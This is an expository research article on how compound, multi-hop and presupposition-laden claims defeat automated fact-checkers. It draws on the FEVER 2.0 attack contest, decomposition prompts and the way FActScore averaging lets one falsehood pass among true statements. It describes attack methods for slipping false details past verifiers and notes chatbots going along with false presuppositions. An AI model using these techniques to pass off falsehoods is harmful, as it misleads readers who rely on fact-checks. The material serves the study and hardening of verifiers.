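# Multi-hop, conjunctive and compositional claims as an attack on automated fact-checkers

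## What does a compound claim demand of an automated fact-checker?

An automated fact-checker, or verifier, is software that tests a claim against written evidence, which it finds or is given, and returns a verdict. Verifiers are meant to take over part of the work of checking claims online, because far more circulate than journalists can check by hand. They do best on short statements of a single fact. Compound claims, whose truth depends on more than one fact, are harder for them and take no technical skill to write.

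The claim "Phillip D'Antoni produced and directed the film Bullitt" is only half true, because D'Antoni produced the film but Peter Yates directed it. The claim is a variant of an example that Thorne and Vlachos (2019) used in *Adversarial attacks against Fact Extraction and VERification* to show how a verifier fails. A typical verifier handles the claim in three steps.

An automated fact-checker first finds documents. Many early systems extracted names, noun phrases and capitalised words from the claim and matched them against the titles of Wikipedia pages, which here leads to the page on Bullitt. The fact-checker next selects passages, often by how closely each sentence resembles the claim. The page's opening sentence, which names Yates as director and D'Antoni as producer, should rank near the top. A language model then compares the claim with that sentence and gives a verdict. The sentence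 supports the part of the claim about the producer but contradicts the part about the director, so the claim as a whole is false.

The evidence is easy to find in this case, and the risk is in the last step. Every content word in the claim, including both names, also appears in the evidence sentence. A model that relies on word overlap will therefore tend to accept the claim, because its only error is pairing "directed" with the wrong man.

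The three steps come from the systems of 2018, but verifiers built on large language models still follow the same outline. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) describes a current design. The system gathers candidate passages, sometimes over several rounds of searching, and keeps at most eight. A language model reads the claim and these passages and gives a verdict, which a few fixed rules then check. Separating the stages makes it possible to tell whether a verifier failed to find the evidence or misused evidence it had found, which the final score doesn't show. Fuller accounts of the pipeline, such as the survey *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2025), add an earlier stage that picks out claims worth checking and a later one that writes a justification, but compound claims cause errors in the three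 steps between them.

### Verdicts, evidence and the FEVER score

Most of the field's vocabulary comes from *FEVER* (Fact Extraction and VERification), a dataset that Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) built from Wikipedia. Each claim in it has one of three labels. "Samuel L. Jackson was in the third movie in the Die Hard film series" is Supported, since his page lists Die Hard 3 among his films. "Schindler's List received no awards" is Refuted by a sentence about its seven Academy Awards. "Shakira is Canadian" is labeled Not Enough Information (NEI), even though her page describes her as Colombian, because a person can hold two citizenships. Thorne and Vlachos's team avoided the words "true" and "false" because the labels describe how a claim relates to a given body of evidence.

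A conjunct is one of the statements joined in a claim that is true only if all of them are true. The Bullitt claim has two, that D'Antoni produced the film and that he directed it. *DeSePtion* (Hidey, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual rule for labelling a pair: Supported if both conjuncts are Supported, Refuted if at least one is Refuted, and NEI otherwise.

Other claims require facts from several documents. A prominent example from FEVER is "The Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA". One Wikipedia page places the riots in Los Angeles County, and another gives that county as the country's most populous. Each document that a verifier must consult is a hop, so this is a 2-hop claim. Jiang, Bordia and colleagues (2020) count hops the same way in *HoVer*, a dataset whose claims require up to four. The Rodney King claim is also multi-hop in the stricter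 sense, because a fact from one document is needed to find or interpret a fact in the other.

*HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018), a collection of questions that require several documents, calls an entity like Los Angeles County a bridge entity. Its example is the question of when the singer and songwriter of Radiohead was born, which requires first working out that the singer is Thom Yorke. The bridge entity links the two documents, and it often appears in the claim only as a description. Here the claim does not contain the words "Los Angeles", so matching names against page titles will not find the county's page. The verifier has to read the page on the riots before it can know which page to open next.

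Gold evidence is the evidence that human annotators marked as sufficient. A claim can have several gold sets. For "Lily James has been on TV", one set is a single sentence about her start in a British television series. Another is a pair of sentences, the first placing her in Downton Abbey and the second identifying Downton Abbey as a television drama. Either set is sufficient, but the second requires both sentences. Researchers often give gold evidence directly to a verifier, so that any error must come from the verdict step and not from search. Gold evidence can be incomplete, however. Expert annotators searched all of Wikipedia, with no suggested time limit, for a 1% sample of FEVER, and their search showed that the ordinary annotators had found about 72% of the usable evidence.

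The FEVER score puts label and evidence together. It is the share of claims for which the verifier gives the correct label and, where that label is Supported or Refuted, also retrieves at least one complete gold set:

$$\text{FEVER score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\Big[\hat{y}_i = y_i \ \wedge\ \big(y_i = \text{NEI}\ \vee\ \exists E \in \mathbf{E}_i:\ E \subseteq \hat{E}_i\big)\Big]$$

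Here $N$ is the number of claims, $y_i$ the correct label of claim $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ the verifier's label, $\mathbf{E}_i$ the collection of gold sets and $\hat{E}_i$ the sentences retrieved. The bracket equals one when the condition inside it holds and zero otherwise. If a verifier labels the Rodney King claim Supported after finding only the sentence about the riots, the answer counts towards label accuracy but not towards the FEVER score. A program that answers NEI to every claim without reading any pages scores 33.33% on a test set with equal numbers of each label.

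### Why FEVER left verifiers exposed

FEVER contains 185,445 claims, enough to train neural networks, whereas earlier collections with usable evidence had a few hundred. How the claims were written explains both the dataset's success and what it misses. Annotators received one sentence from the introduction of a popular Wikipedia page and wrote claims that each contained a single piece of information about the page's subject. They could make a claim harder by drawing on the opening sentences of linked pages, which produced claims like the Rodney King one. They then altered their claims in six ways, such as negating them or swapping one entity for another. In a separate stage, annotators labelled the results and marked the evidence. Claims averaged 9.4 words and punctuation marks.

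Short claims about one thing seldom need much evidence. Hidey and colleagues found that in the development set, the portion reserved for tuning systems, 83.18% of the Supported and Refuted claims need only one piece of evidence and 89% need only one Wikipedia page. Thorne and colleagues give matching figures for the dataset: 16.82% of claims require several sentences and 12.15% require several pages. These proportions seem to result more from the procedure used to build the dataset than from the language or the annotators. *CFEVER* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2024) followed the same procedure with Chinese Wikipedia and 30,012 new claims, and again, for between 87% and 90% of the claims that had evidence, the evidence came from one page.

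A verifier could fail on every claim that needs several pieces of evidence and still reach a FEVER score of nearly 89%. The development set has equal numbers of each label, so Supported and Refuted claims make up two thirds of it, and those that need several pieces of evidence make up about 11% of the whole set. The winner of the first FEVER contest scored 64.21%, as Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) report in *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task*, so teams at that level had much more to gain from single-sentence claims than from compound ones.

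An earlier system by members of Hidey's group retrieved the complete evidence 86% of the time when one sentence sufficed, but only 17% of the time when a claim needed two sentences and 3% when it needed three or more.

The contest entries also differed in how they combined evidence. The winning team joined all the selected sentences into one text before judging the claim. Another entry judged the claim against each sentence separately and then took a majority vote. Voting is reasonable when a single sentence can settle the claim, as it usually can in FEVER, but it cannot work for the Rodney King claim because neither sentence supports that claim alone. Even a perfectly accurate judge would return NEI for both sentences.

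Search was the larger problem overall. The FEVER team's first system correctly labelled 80.82% of development claims when it was given gold evidence sentences (NotEnoughInfo claims have none, so the team substituted a sentence from a related page). Accuracy fell to 52.09% when the system had to find its own evidence, and to 32.57% when that evidence also had to be correct.

### Five kinds of compound claim

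The simplest compound claims join facts about one subject. Hidey and colleagues generated them automatically by linking two FEVER claims about the same subject with "and", as in "Janet Leigh was from New York and was an author". The evidence is usually on one page, so the difficulty is checking each conjunct separately. Leigh's page confirms that she was an author but has nothing about New York, so the claim is NEI under the rule above, but a verifier that stops at the first match will label it Supported.

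Search is harder when a claim depends on a chain of facts across documents. Pavlíček and colleagues use an invented case, "The founder of Acme was born in France". Three passages together establish it: Mira founded Acme, Mira was born in Alder, and Alder is a city in France. The third passage shares no content word with the claim except "France", which many other passages in a large collection also mention. The evidence packet is also limited in size. After each round of searching, the system in their study chooses passages afresh by their fit to the original claim, so a newly found passage can displace one that an earlier step depended on.

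Checking a claim about a quantity or a comparison takes an operation, such as counting, as well as a lookup. An annotator wrote "India borders 6 countries" from a sentence that lists Pakistan, China, Nepal, Bhutan, Myanmar and Bangladesh. The sentence doesn't give the number, so the verifier has to count. It also has to interpret numbers correctly, since under the FEVER guidelines, evidence that a person won five Academy Awards supports the claim that they won three. To check that Iron Maiden and AC/DC come from the same country, the verifier has to find each band's country and compare the two.

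Claims of uniqueness or absence are easier to refute than to support. "Lesotho is the smallest country in Africa" is refuted by one smaller African country. If it were true, supporting it would require the area of every country on the continent, or a source that had already compared them. Similarly, one award refutes "Schindler's List received no awards", but a single sentence that mentions no awards could not establish it. Verifiers look for passages that resemble the claim, and there is no such passage to find when the claim is about an absence.

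The last kind contains no false statements. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, rearrange true statements to mislead. In their illustration, Mike is violent towards Amy, she leaves him, and she later goes out with John. A second version places the outing with John before the violence, so her behaviour seems to have provoked it. Each event happened, but the order and the implied blame are false, and a verifier that checks statements one at a time has no false statement to detect. These texts run to a paragraph or more, much longer than a FEVER claim, but as with other compound claims, their truth depends on more than one fact.

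Real claims often combine these kinds. The Rodney King claim is a chain that ends in a superlative, and it can be checked only because a Wikipedia sentence happens to state the superlative directly.

### When a hard claim is an attack

Thorne and Vlachos use "adversarial claim" to mean a statement written deliberately to make a verifier predict wrongly. Liu and colleagues require that the claim stay fluent and keep a consistent label, so that a failure reflects bad reasoning and not sensitivity to noise. An error on a garbled sentence is little evidence about the verifier's grasp of facts, and if the label is disputed, the verifier may have been right. People must therefore be able to read the claim, check it against the evidence and agree on the answer. The second FEVER contest, in 2019, required this. Attackers submitted each claim with its label and evidence, and the organisers reviewed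 the submissions by hand and reduced each team's score in proportion to the claims they rejected. The accepted claims, many of them compound, roughly halved the FEVER score of the 2018 winner.

Compound claims suit an attacker because they look like ordinary sentences and require very little access to the system. Many other attacks on claims misspell words or swap letters for lookalike symbols, which a reader may notice and a filter can repair. A compound claim such as "Phillip D'Antoni produced and directed the film Bullitt" needs no such changes. *Adversarial evidence* attacks, which plant or alter the documents a verifier will read, require some control over its sources, and that is hard to get when the system searches the open web. *DECEIVE-AFC* (2026), a study of attacks on search-enabled verifiers built on language models, therefore treats the claim itself as the more practical route,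 where the attacker only has to submit a sentence and doesn't need to know how the system works.

Many compound claims are written without any intent to harm, but the verifier faces the same task whatever the writer intended. Professional fact-checkers routinely have to combine several sources, and the annotator who wrote the Rodney King claim was only following instructions to use a linked page. Datasets such as HoVer contain long chains because their makers wanted a harder search problem, and researchers still design verifiers around them. *ReflectFact* (2026) tests a system of language-model agents on HoVer and a similar collection.

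The intent behind a claim affects how to interpret error rates. An attacker keeps the claims that work and discards the rest, so a high failure rate on attack claims is partly due to selection and is not an estimate for compound claims in general. Benchmarks that aren't designed as attacks can be skewed in the same way. For HotpotQA, Yang and colleagues set aside the 60% of multi-hop questions that their own model answered correctly with high confidence, and drew the development and test sets only from the rest.

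## What did the first compound-claim attacks find?

The second FEVER contest, in 2019, tested a range of working verifiers on compound claims. *The Second Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER2.0) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2019) describes its three phases. "Builders" submitted verifiers trained on FEVER, "breakers" wrote claims to make those verifiers fail, and "fixers" tried to repair the weaknesses. The breakers had eight targets: the four best systems of the 2018 contest, the FEVER team's baseline and three new entries. They could submit trial batches of 50 claims twice a day and see how every target scored, so they could learn what worked before submitting up to 1,000 claims.

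Hidey and colleagues submitted the largest set of claims of any competing team and published it the following year. They also entered their own verifier and were the only fixers, so their paper covers both how they built the claims and a system designed to withstand them.

They divide their 1,000 claims into 417 with several propositions, 313 about dates and times, and 270 with ambiguous names or substituted words. A finer breakdown in the same paper lists 129 conjunctions, 287 multi-hop claims and 50 claims with an unverifiable phrase added, for a total of 466. The 417 apparently excludes the 50 added-phrase claims, because the total for names and words is exactly 50 too high. Another 55 claims, which the paper counts under dates, compare events across two pages. About half the set is therefore compound by the definition used here.

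### How the contest scored an attack

The contest measured an attack by its potency, the average share of its claims on which the targets failed. For a breaker $b$ and a set of target systems $S$, Thorne and Vlachos define it, and a version adjusted for the quality of the claims, as

$$\text{Potency}(b) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S}\big(1 - \text{FEVER}_{s,b}\big) \qquad\quad \text{Adjusted potency}(b) = r_b \times \text{Potency}(b)$$

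Here $\text{FEVER}_{s,b}$ is the FEVER score of system $s$ on the breaker's accepted claims, and $r_b$ is the share of submitted claims that the organisers accepted as grammatical, correctly labelled and within the annotation guidelines. Rejected claims don't count towards potency, so only the adjustment penalises a breaker for submitting them. The claims from Hidey's team had a potency of 68.51% and an acceptance rate of 81.44%, which gives an adjusted potency of 55.79%.

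Even ordinary claims have some potency by this formula. The eight targets averaged a FEVER score of about 58% on the original FEVER test set, so those claims would have a potency of about 42%. An attack with a potency of 50% is therefore only about 8 points more potent than ordinary claims.

The FEVER score also treats the three labels unequally, because it requires no evidence for NEI claims. A verifier that finds nothing relevant and defaults to NEI gets full credit for an NEI claim, even if its search was poor.

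### How the team built the claims

A program wrote each conjunction by joining two FEVER claims and derived its label from theirs. One conjunction, labelled NEI, joins a claim that Sally Hawkins acts in the film Blue Jasmine with a claim about where it was filmed. None of the 129 conjunctions is Supported, so the set can't show whether a verifier wrongly rejects true conjunctions.

The team wrote the multi-hop claims by hand. They chose a FEVER claim whose evidence page mentioned another entity with its own page, and added a fact from that second page. For example, they extended "The Nice Guys is a 2016 action comedy film" with "directed by a Danish screenwriter known for the film Lethal Weapon". The director, Shane Black, did write Lethal Weapon but is American, so the claim is not Supported. Black is the bridge entity, and since the claim doesn't name him, a verifier has to get his name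 from the page on The Nice Guys before it can look him up. Some claims in the group are easier to search for. One describes the director of Goosebumps as the man who co-wrote Shark Tale, but also names him as Rob Letterman, which leads straight to the second page.

To create claims with an unverifiable phrase, the team added a detail that had no evidence in Wikipedia. For example, adding "born in Seattle" to "Duff McKagan is an American citizen" changed the label to NEI. The evidence for the original claim still matches most of the words in the new one.

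The last kind requires comparing dates from two pages. The team searched Wikipedia for sentences with phrases such as "the first governor of", then wrote claims relating events in the lives of the person and the place. One says that the Indiana Territory's first governor "lived long enough to see it become a state". The claim gives neither his name nor any date, so a verifier must identify him as William Henry Harrison and find that he died in 1841 and that Indiana became a state in 1816. It must also understand that "lived long enough to see" means he died after statehood.

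### Potency by kind and label

Hidey and colleagues report the following potencies against the contest's systems, with the number of claims in brackets.

| Kind of claim | Supported | Refuted | NEI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | none | 55% (54) | 63% (75) |
| Multi-hop | 88% (100) | 93% (88) | 50% (99) |
| Added unverifiable phrase | none | none | 50% (50) |
| Multi-hop date comparison | 98% (46) | 98% (5) | 29% (4) |

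Multi-hop claims, which need evidence from more than one page, were far more potent than claims about a single subject, but only when the correct label was Supported or Refuted. When the correct label was Not Enough Info (NEI), the potency of multi-hop claims dropped from about 90% to 50%. The scoring rule probably explains much of this drop. A verifier that never reaches the second page will often answer NEI, which loses the point on a Supported claim but gets it on an NEI claim.

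The date-comparison figures are based on very few claims outside the Supported group. Eight systems judging five Refuted claims produce 40 verdicts, so 98% would mean a single success.

The organisers' own breakdown counts only accepted claims and pools the three labels. On 130 multi-hop claims from Hidey's team, the eight systems gave the right label 52% of the time on average, but their average FEVER score was 32%, so about a fifth of the verdicts were right without complete evidence. On 50 conjunctions, they gave the right label 43% of the time and had a FEVER score of 38%. Missing evidence therefore accounts for a good part of the failure on multi-hop claims but very little of it on conjunctions.

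### Failures of search and failures of judgement

Hidey and colleagues also tested two of their own verifiers on the development half of their claims. The baseline was essentially their contest entry. It gathered pages through Google and keyword search, selected sentences from them, and used BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, to reach a verdict.

The improved system added a step that re-ranked the candidate pages in sequence, so that the choice of one page could influence the next. It then picked evidence sentences one at a time, predicted a label after each, and averaged the predictions to reach a final verdict. In the paper's example, the claim is "Michelle Obama's husband was born in Kenya". After a sentence saying that Obama was born in Hawaii, the label should still be NEI, because nothing yet connects him to Michelle Obama. Once a second sentence identifies him as her husband,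 the label should change to Refuted. Hand-written rules handled simple dates.

| Kind of claim | System | Correct label | Complete evidence found | FEVER score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | Baseline | 17% | 92% | 17% |
| Conjunction | Improved | 41% | 92% | 41% |
| Multi-hop | Baseline | 56% | 29% | 20% |
| Multi-hop | Improved | 34% | 45% | 17% |
| Added unverifiable phrase | Baseline | 48% | not applicable | 48% |
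| Added unverifiable phrase | Improved | 80% | not applicable | 80% |
| Multi-hop date comparison | Baseline | 3% | 10% | 0% |
| Multi-hop date comparison | Improved | 3% | 14% | 0% |

On conjunctions, the baseline found the evidence 92% of the time but gave the right label only 17% of the time. The first figure excludes NEI claims, which have no gold evidence to find. The unrounded figures are consistent with 10 correct labels out of 59 claims, and with evidence found for 23 of the 25 Refuted claims. If those counts are right, the baseline mislabeled 49 claims. At most 34 of these were NEI, so at least 15 were Refuted, and the baseline lacked the evidence for at most two of them. The verdict step, not search, was therefore at fault for at least 13 claims, which the baseline mislabeled even though it had selected the refuting evidence.

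Multi-hop claims show the opposite pattern. The baseline labelled 56% of them correctly but found complete evidence for only 29%. Here the figures fit a set of 86 claims, all with gold evidence. The baseline had complete evidence for only 17 of its 48 correct labels, and the other 31 were guesses or inferences from partial evidence.

The improved system searched better, finding complete evidence for 45% of the multi-hop claims, up from 29%, but its label accuracy fell from 56% to 34%. Both changes are statistically significant at the 5% level. In the same reconstructed counts, it had complete evidence for 39 claims, 14 more than the baseline, but both complete evidence and the correct label for only 15, two fewer than the baseline. Most of the fall in accuracy therefore came from claims that the baseline had labelled correctly without complete evidence. This makes the drop less alarming than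 it looks, but the result is still poor because the system mislabelled 24 claims for which it had all the evidence it needed.

Hidey and colleagues suspect that the model had learned patterns in claim wording or label frequency rather than how claims relate to evidence. The averaging may also have contributed. On a 2-hop claim, the correct label after one sentence is NEI, and the final verdict includes that early prediction even when the second sentence provides the missing evidence. The published comparisons don't isolate this effect.

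For example, the improved system's search succeeded on the claim "Honeymoon is a major-label record by Elizabeth Woolridge Grant". It retrieved both the page on Grant, who is the singer Lana Del Rey, and the page on her album, while the baseline retrieved the article on honeymoons.

Finding the right pages was not enough for the improved system to compare dates. One claim stated that the most valuable player of the 1976 Canada Cup, an ice hockey tournament, was born before the tournament was first held. The system found the pages on the tournament and on the player, Bobby Orr, but could not infer that his birth in 1948 came before the event in 1976. Its date rules could turn "3 years after 2009" into 2012 and check that year against one in the evidence, but they could not compare two events from different pages. On the team's claims with simple rewritten dates, where such rules apply, accuracy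 rose from 31% to 54%.

Accuracy improved most clearly on claims with added phrases, rising from 48% to 80%. The baseline had given the wrong verdict on "Home for the Holidays stars an actress born in Georgia" despite retrieving the right sentence for the part that could be checked. Predicting a label after each sentence seems to have made the improved system better at detecting when part of a claim was unresolved.

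These changes raised the system's FEVER score on all the breakers' claims from 32.92% to 36.61%, which put it in second place. Papelo came first with 37.31%, although it was designed only for single-hop claims and had been among the weaker entries on ordinary FEVER claims. Many of the contest's attack claims were not compound, and components built for multi-hop claims gave no decisive advantage in the overall score.

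### The rival attacks

Niewiński, Pszona and Janicka (2019, *TMLab*), a team at Samsung's research institute in Poland, were the winning breakers. They modified GPT-2, OpenAI's text generator of that year, to write sentences around a list of chosen words. For each claim, they picked a random Wikipedia article and a second article linked near its beginning. They gave the generator sentences from both articles and selected words from the second, and made it start its sentence with the title of the first. The resulting claims mix facts about two subjects, so one sentence of evidence will seldom settle them.

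One generated claim described Remmina, a remote desktop program for Linux and related systems, as a client "for Windows" that "must run as a user on a Linux system". Such a claim is hard to check partly because it is confused. Two linguists independently labelled the generated claims and agreed on 58.5% of them. They judged 72.6% Refuted and only 4.3% Supported, so the team had to write Supported claims by hand, using tricks such as double negation and paraphrase as well as long chains of reasoning. The final submission contained 104 generated claims and 51 handwritten ones.

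The strongest entry had a potency of 78.80%, and the organisers accepted 84.81% of its claims, for an adjusted potency of 66.83%. (Hidey's paper gives the unadjusted potency as 79.97%, which does not yield the official result when multiplied by the acceptance rate.) According to the organisers' breakdown, the targets had an average FEVER score of 38% on the 44 accepted generated claims and zero on nine handwritten paraphrases. The 38% was the same as on the conjunctions from Hidey's team and higher than on that team's multi-hop claims, so the fact-mixing did not make this entry the strongest.

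Kim and Allan's compound claims, described in *FEVER Breaker's Run of Team NbAuzDrLqg*, were the most effective in the contest, though the pair placed third among the qualifying teams. About half of their 203 claims were area comparisons that a program generated from a template. These relied on the rule that if region A lies inside region B, and B is smaller than C, then A is smaller than C. For example, three sentences on three pages refute the claim "The area of Nerva, Spain is larger than the area of Madhya Pradesh": Nerva is a town in the province of Huelva, Huelva covers 10,148 square kilometres, and the Indian state of Madhya Pradesh covers 308,252. The claim doesn't mention Huelva, so a verifier has to find the province and then use its area to draw a conclusion about the town.

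All eight systems had a FEVER score of zero on the 38 area comparisons that the organisers accepted and tested. This score slightly exaggerates the failure, because the evidence requirement favours the route through Huelva and a verifier could reach the same conclusion through the wider region of Andalusia. But the systems also gave the right label only 16% of the time, well below the one in three expected from random guessing. Kim and Allan had expected the typical error to be NEI, the natural answer for a system that has no figure for Nerva's area.

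The adjustment for badly formed claims decided their placing. Their potency was 79.66%, well above the 68.51% of Hidey's team, but the organisers accepted only 64.71% of their claims, which lowered the figure to 51.54%. Much of the loss came from a different attack in their set, which used sentences that call something "not clear". Annotators rejected 85% of those claims. The organisers' own entry, which rewrote FEVER claims with simple patterns and negations, reached 49.68%.

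Hidey and colleagues argue that their set of claims looks weaker than it was because it was larger and more varied than their rivals' sets, and that their 200 most effective claims had a much higher potency than those smaller sets. Multi-hop claims were effective, but Hidey and colleagues are comparing their best claims, selected after the results were known, with everything the other teams submitted.

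### How far the results carry

Most of these findings rest on a few dozen claims of each kind. Results also varied widely between systems. On conjunctions, the standard deviation of the FEVER score across the eight systems was 18 points. The systems were not fully independent either, because two of the new entries reused the page search from Athene, one of the 2018 systems. A claim that defeated this search could therefore count as three failures. These problems make small differences in potency between kinds of claim unreliable, but the broad contrast between search and judgement is large enough to hold despite them.

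All the target systems are also long out of date. The strongest used BERT, and none used a large language model, which most verifiers now use as the judge. There has been little research on defences since. In a 2025 survey, Liu and colleagues counted 38 attacks on claims and found defences aimed at only 10 of them. One defence, the 2022 system AdMIRaL, improved evidence search on the claims from Hidey's team. The survey lists area comparisons and multi-hop date comparisons as unsolved, but this reflects missing experiments more than recorded failures, because the tests of large language models it describes used surface changes such as typing errors and swapped synonyms.

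## How does one false detail pass unnoticed among true ones?

In the 2019 tests, a verifier could have the sentence that refuted a conjunction and still give the wrong label. This is partly because one false conjunct makes the whole claim false, while the claim's resemblance to the evidence is more like an average across its conjuncts. If nine conjuncts out of ten are true, about nine tenths of the claim can match a good source, and every true conjunct added improves the match while the claim stays false.

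*Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval* (2026) documents an extreme case in models that match images with captions. Its tests add one plausible but wrong detail to a short, correct description of an image. This should lower the description's score for similarity to the image, but it can raise it. The tests used images rather than evidence passages, but many verifiers also choose passages by a similarity score.

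*LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* (2026) found that repeating the irrelevant or partly true elements of a claim can draw a verifier's attention away from the false one. Changing the subject altogether, for example by attacking the speaker, had almost no effect on verifiers that had gold evidence.

### Reading the claim as a whole

A model that compares a whole claim with the evidence returns one label for the whole claim. A Refuted label in its training data does not mark which words are wrong, and nothing requires the model to check each part when it is used. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, could check each part without being told to.

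*CLATTER* (Eliav, Cattan and colleagues, 2025) asked models whether a source text supported an AI-written claim. Two of the researchers read the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview on 40 claims. Each claim held about 4.5 separate facts, but without guidance the models divided it into only 1.6 parts on average. They skipped some content in roughly one claim in ten and identified the right evidence for about 70% of the parts. They made no mistakes in combining their findings into a verdict. The weakness was therefore in how they examined the parts, although a model may check a detail without writing the check down.

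The CLATTER instructions make the model split the claim, look for a passage that supports or contradicts each part, and label each part supported, contradicted or neither. The model may accept the claim only if every part is supported. With these instructions, the two models divided claims into about three parts and found the right evidence for 97% to 98% of them.

Across three datasets, the instructions raised the accuracy of four reasoning models by an average of 3.76 points. QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 gained between 5 and 6 points, o4-mini about 3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro only 1. O4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the most accurate without the instructions, so stronger models seem to lose less accuracy by reading a claim as a whole. Four models without built-in reasoning gained about 2 points on average but did worse on summaries, some slightly and others by a lot.

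Eliav and colleagues also added the instructions one at a time, using 100 claims from each dataset. The figures below show percentage accuracy averaged over all eight models.

| Instructions | Factual claims | Long answers | Summaries | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0 | 82.6 | 68.8 | 74.1 |
| Split the claim | 71.1 | 80.5 | 68.3 | 73.3 |
| Split, and use three labels | 73.1 | 79.5 | 72.3 | 75.0 |
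| Split, use three labels and cite evidence | 74.5 | 83.1 | 71.6 | 76.4 |

Splitting a claim into parts lowered average accuracy by 0.8 points when used alone. The largest gains came once the models had to distinguish contradicted parts from unmentioned ones and produce evidence for each. A model can list a false detail and still accept it along with the true ones, but this is harder when the model has to cite a sentence that supports that detail.

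An alternative is to have the verifier label the whole claim "partly supported". Eliav and colleagues rejected this label because it hides whether the evidence contradicts the rest of the claim or just doesn't mention it. They left it out of their comparison, so their results don't show how well it would work.

### False details inside descriptions

A sentence can contain a false detail without asserting it. Linguists call information that a speaker takes for granted a presupposition. In an example from *Are Natural Language Inference Models IMPPRESsive?* (2020), the question "Did Jordan eat some of the cake?" asserts nothing, but the words "the cake" still presuppose that there is a cake. *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (2025) cites research showing that presuppositions often persuade people more than direct assertions do.

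In a multi-hop claim, the description of a bridge entity identifies what the main statement is about. A verifier may use this description to find the right page without checking whether every detail in it is true.

*ReflectFact* gives the example of a claim about "a 2017 American black comedy crime film". The film is *War Dogs*, which came out in 2016, so the year should have refuted the claim. In the example, one agent's job is to replace the description with the name of what it refers to. The agent correctly identifies the film and substitutes "War Dogs" for the whole description, which deletes the wrong year. Later steps receive only the rewritten claim, so none of them checks when the film came out.

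The error is hard to notice because the agent did its own task correctly. It could identify the film only by accepting a description that didn't quite fit. The same substitution would turn the 2019 attack claim about The Nice Guys into a true sentence, because replacing the description of its "Danish" director with "Shane Black" removes the false nationality.

ReflectFact tries to fix this by re-checking each reasoning step. The model receives the step's input and output together, with a reminder that this is a fact-checking task and an instruction to report any inconsistency. If it finds one, it redoes the step. Without this check, the system's macro-F1, an accuracy measure that weights each label equally, fell from about 74 to 70 on 4-hop HoVer claims. The check also covers other kinds of reasoning error, so it is unknown how much of that drop came from lost details. A more direct safeguard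 would be to keep the description as a separate statement, "War Dogs is a 2017 American black comedy crime film", and check it like any other.

Chatbots also tend not to challenge false presuppositions. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, turned about 13,000 claims into queries with five levels of presupposition, from a neutral question to a demand for an article with citations. Reasoning models failed to challenge between 26% and 42% of the false claims overall, and between 37% and 70% at the strongest level. Reasoning improved overall accuracy by only 2 to 11%. Some of the improvement on false claims may have come from models disagreeing more often in general. When Qwen 3 8B used reasoning, its accuracy rose from 55% to 67% on false claims but fell from 77% to 70% on true ones.

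These rates probably overstate the risk for a verifier. Sathyanathan and colleagues suggest that the models assume the user wants agreement, whereas a verifier is told to judge the claim. *Accommodation and Epistemic Vigilance* (Cheng, Hawkins and Jurafsky, 2026) likewise attributes the failure to challenge harmful beliefs to accommodation, a listener's readiness to go along with what a speaker takes for granted. The queries also differ from the War Dogs claim because the user assumes the main claim rather than a detail used to identify something.

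### How averaging hides a falsehood

Longer texts raise a separate problem, because many systems give them a score instead of a verdict. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, introduced a widely used method. A language model breaks a text into "atomic facts", short statements that each convey one piece of information, and checks each against a source such as Wikipedia. The score of a text $y$ is the share of its statements $A_y$ that the source $C$ supports:

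$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[a \text{ is supported by } C]$$

Every statement has equal weight. If exactly one of $n$ statements is false, the score is $1 - 1/n$, so one falsehood among ten statements leaves a score of 0.9. Suppose a system accepts any text that scores at least $t$. It will then accept a text with $k$ false statements whenever

$$1 - \frac{k}{n} \geq t, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad n \geq \frac{k}{1-t}$$

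With a pass mark of 0.8, any text of five or more statements can contain one falsehood and still pass. ChatGPT's sentences in the FActScore study contained 4.4 statements on average, so a typical sentence with one error would narrowly fail, but adding a second, fully accurate sentence would make the text pass. ChatGPT's biographies averaged about 35 statements, and at that length a text with one falsehood scores 0.97 and a text with seven still scores 0.8.

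A better model doesn't remove this effect, because the calculation already assumes that it judges every statement correctly.

Min and colleagues define FActScore as the percentage of statements that a given source supports, averaged over many texts to compare language models. They don't include a pass mark. They chose a percentage over an all-or-nothing rule because that rule gives zero both to a text with two thirds of its statements supported and to one with a tenth. They also considered labels for partial support too subjective for annotators to apply consistently. A percentage makes sense for comparing models, but a high average doesn't establish that any particular text is true. If a model put one falsehood into every 35-statement biography, it would score 97% even though none of the biographies would be entirely correct.

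Later methods keep the same basic calculation. The Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE) checks statements against web search results instead of Wikipedia, and *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, restates the assumption of equal weights. Several methods also reward a text for including enough information. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses one such measure, F1@K, which combines precision $P$ with recall $R_K$. For a text with $S$ supported and $N$ unsupported statements, and a target of $K$ supported ones,

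$$P = \frac{S}{S+N}, \qquad R_K = \min\left(\frac{S}{K}, 1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2PR_K}{P+R_K}$$

This measure penalises very short texts, but it can increase the reward for surrounding a false statement with true ones. If the target is 20 and a text contains nine true statements and one false one, precision is 0.9 and recall is 0.45, for a combined score of 0.6. Adding ten true statements raises all three to 0.95, even though the false statement remains.

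One falsehood in a 35-statement biography changes its precision score by less than 3 points, so it can easily go unnoticed among differences caused by the scoring method. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) calls such scores "mere proxies for factuality". In its tests, filtering out irrelevant statements lowered precision on biographies by 4 to 7 points for methods that write long responses. Two scoring runs on the same responses produced identical lists of statements less than half the time.

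### Tests with one falsehood among many truths

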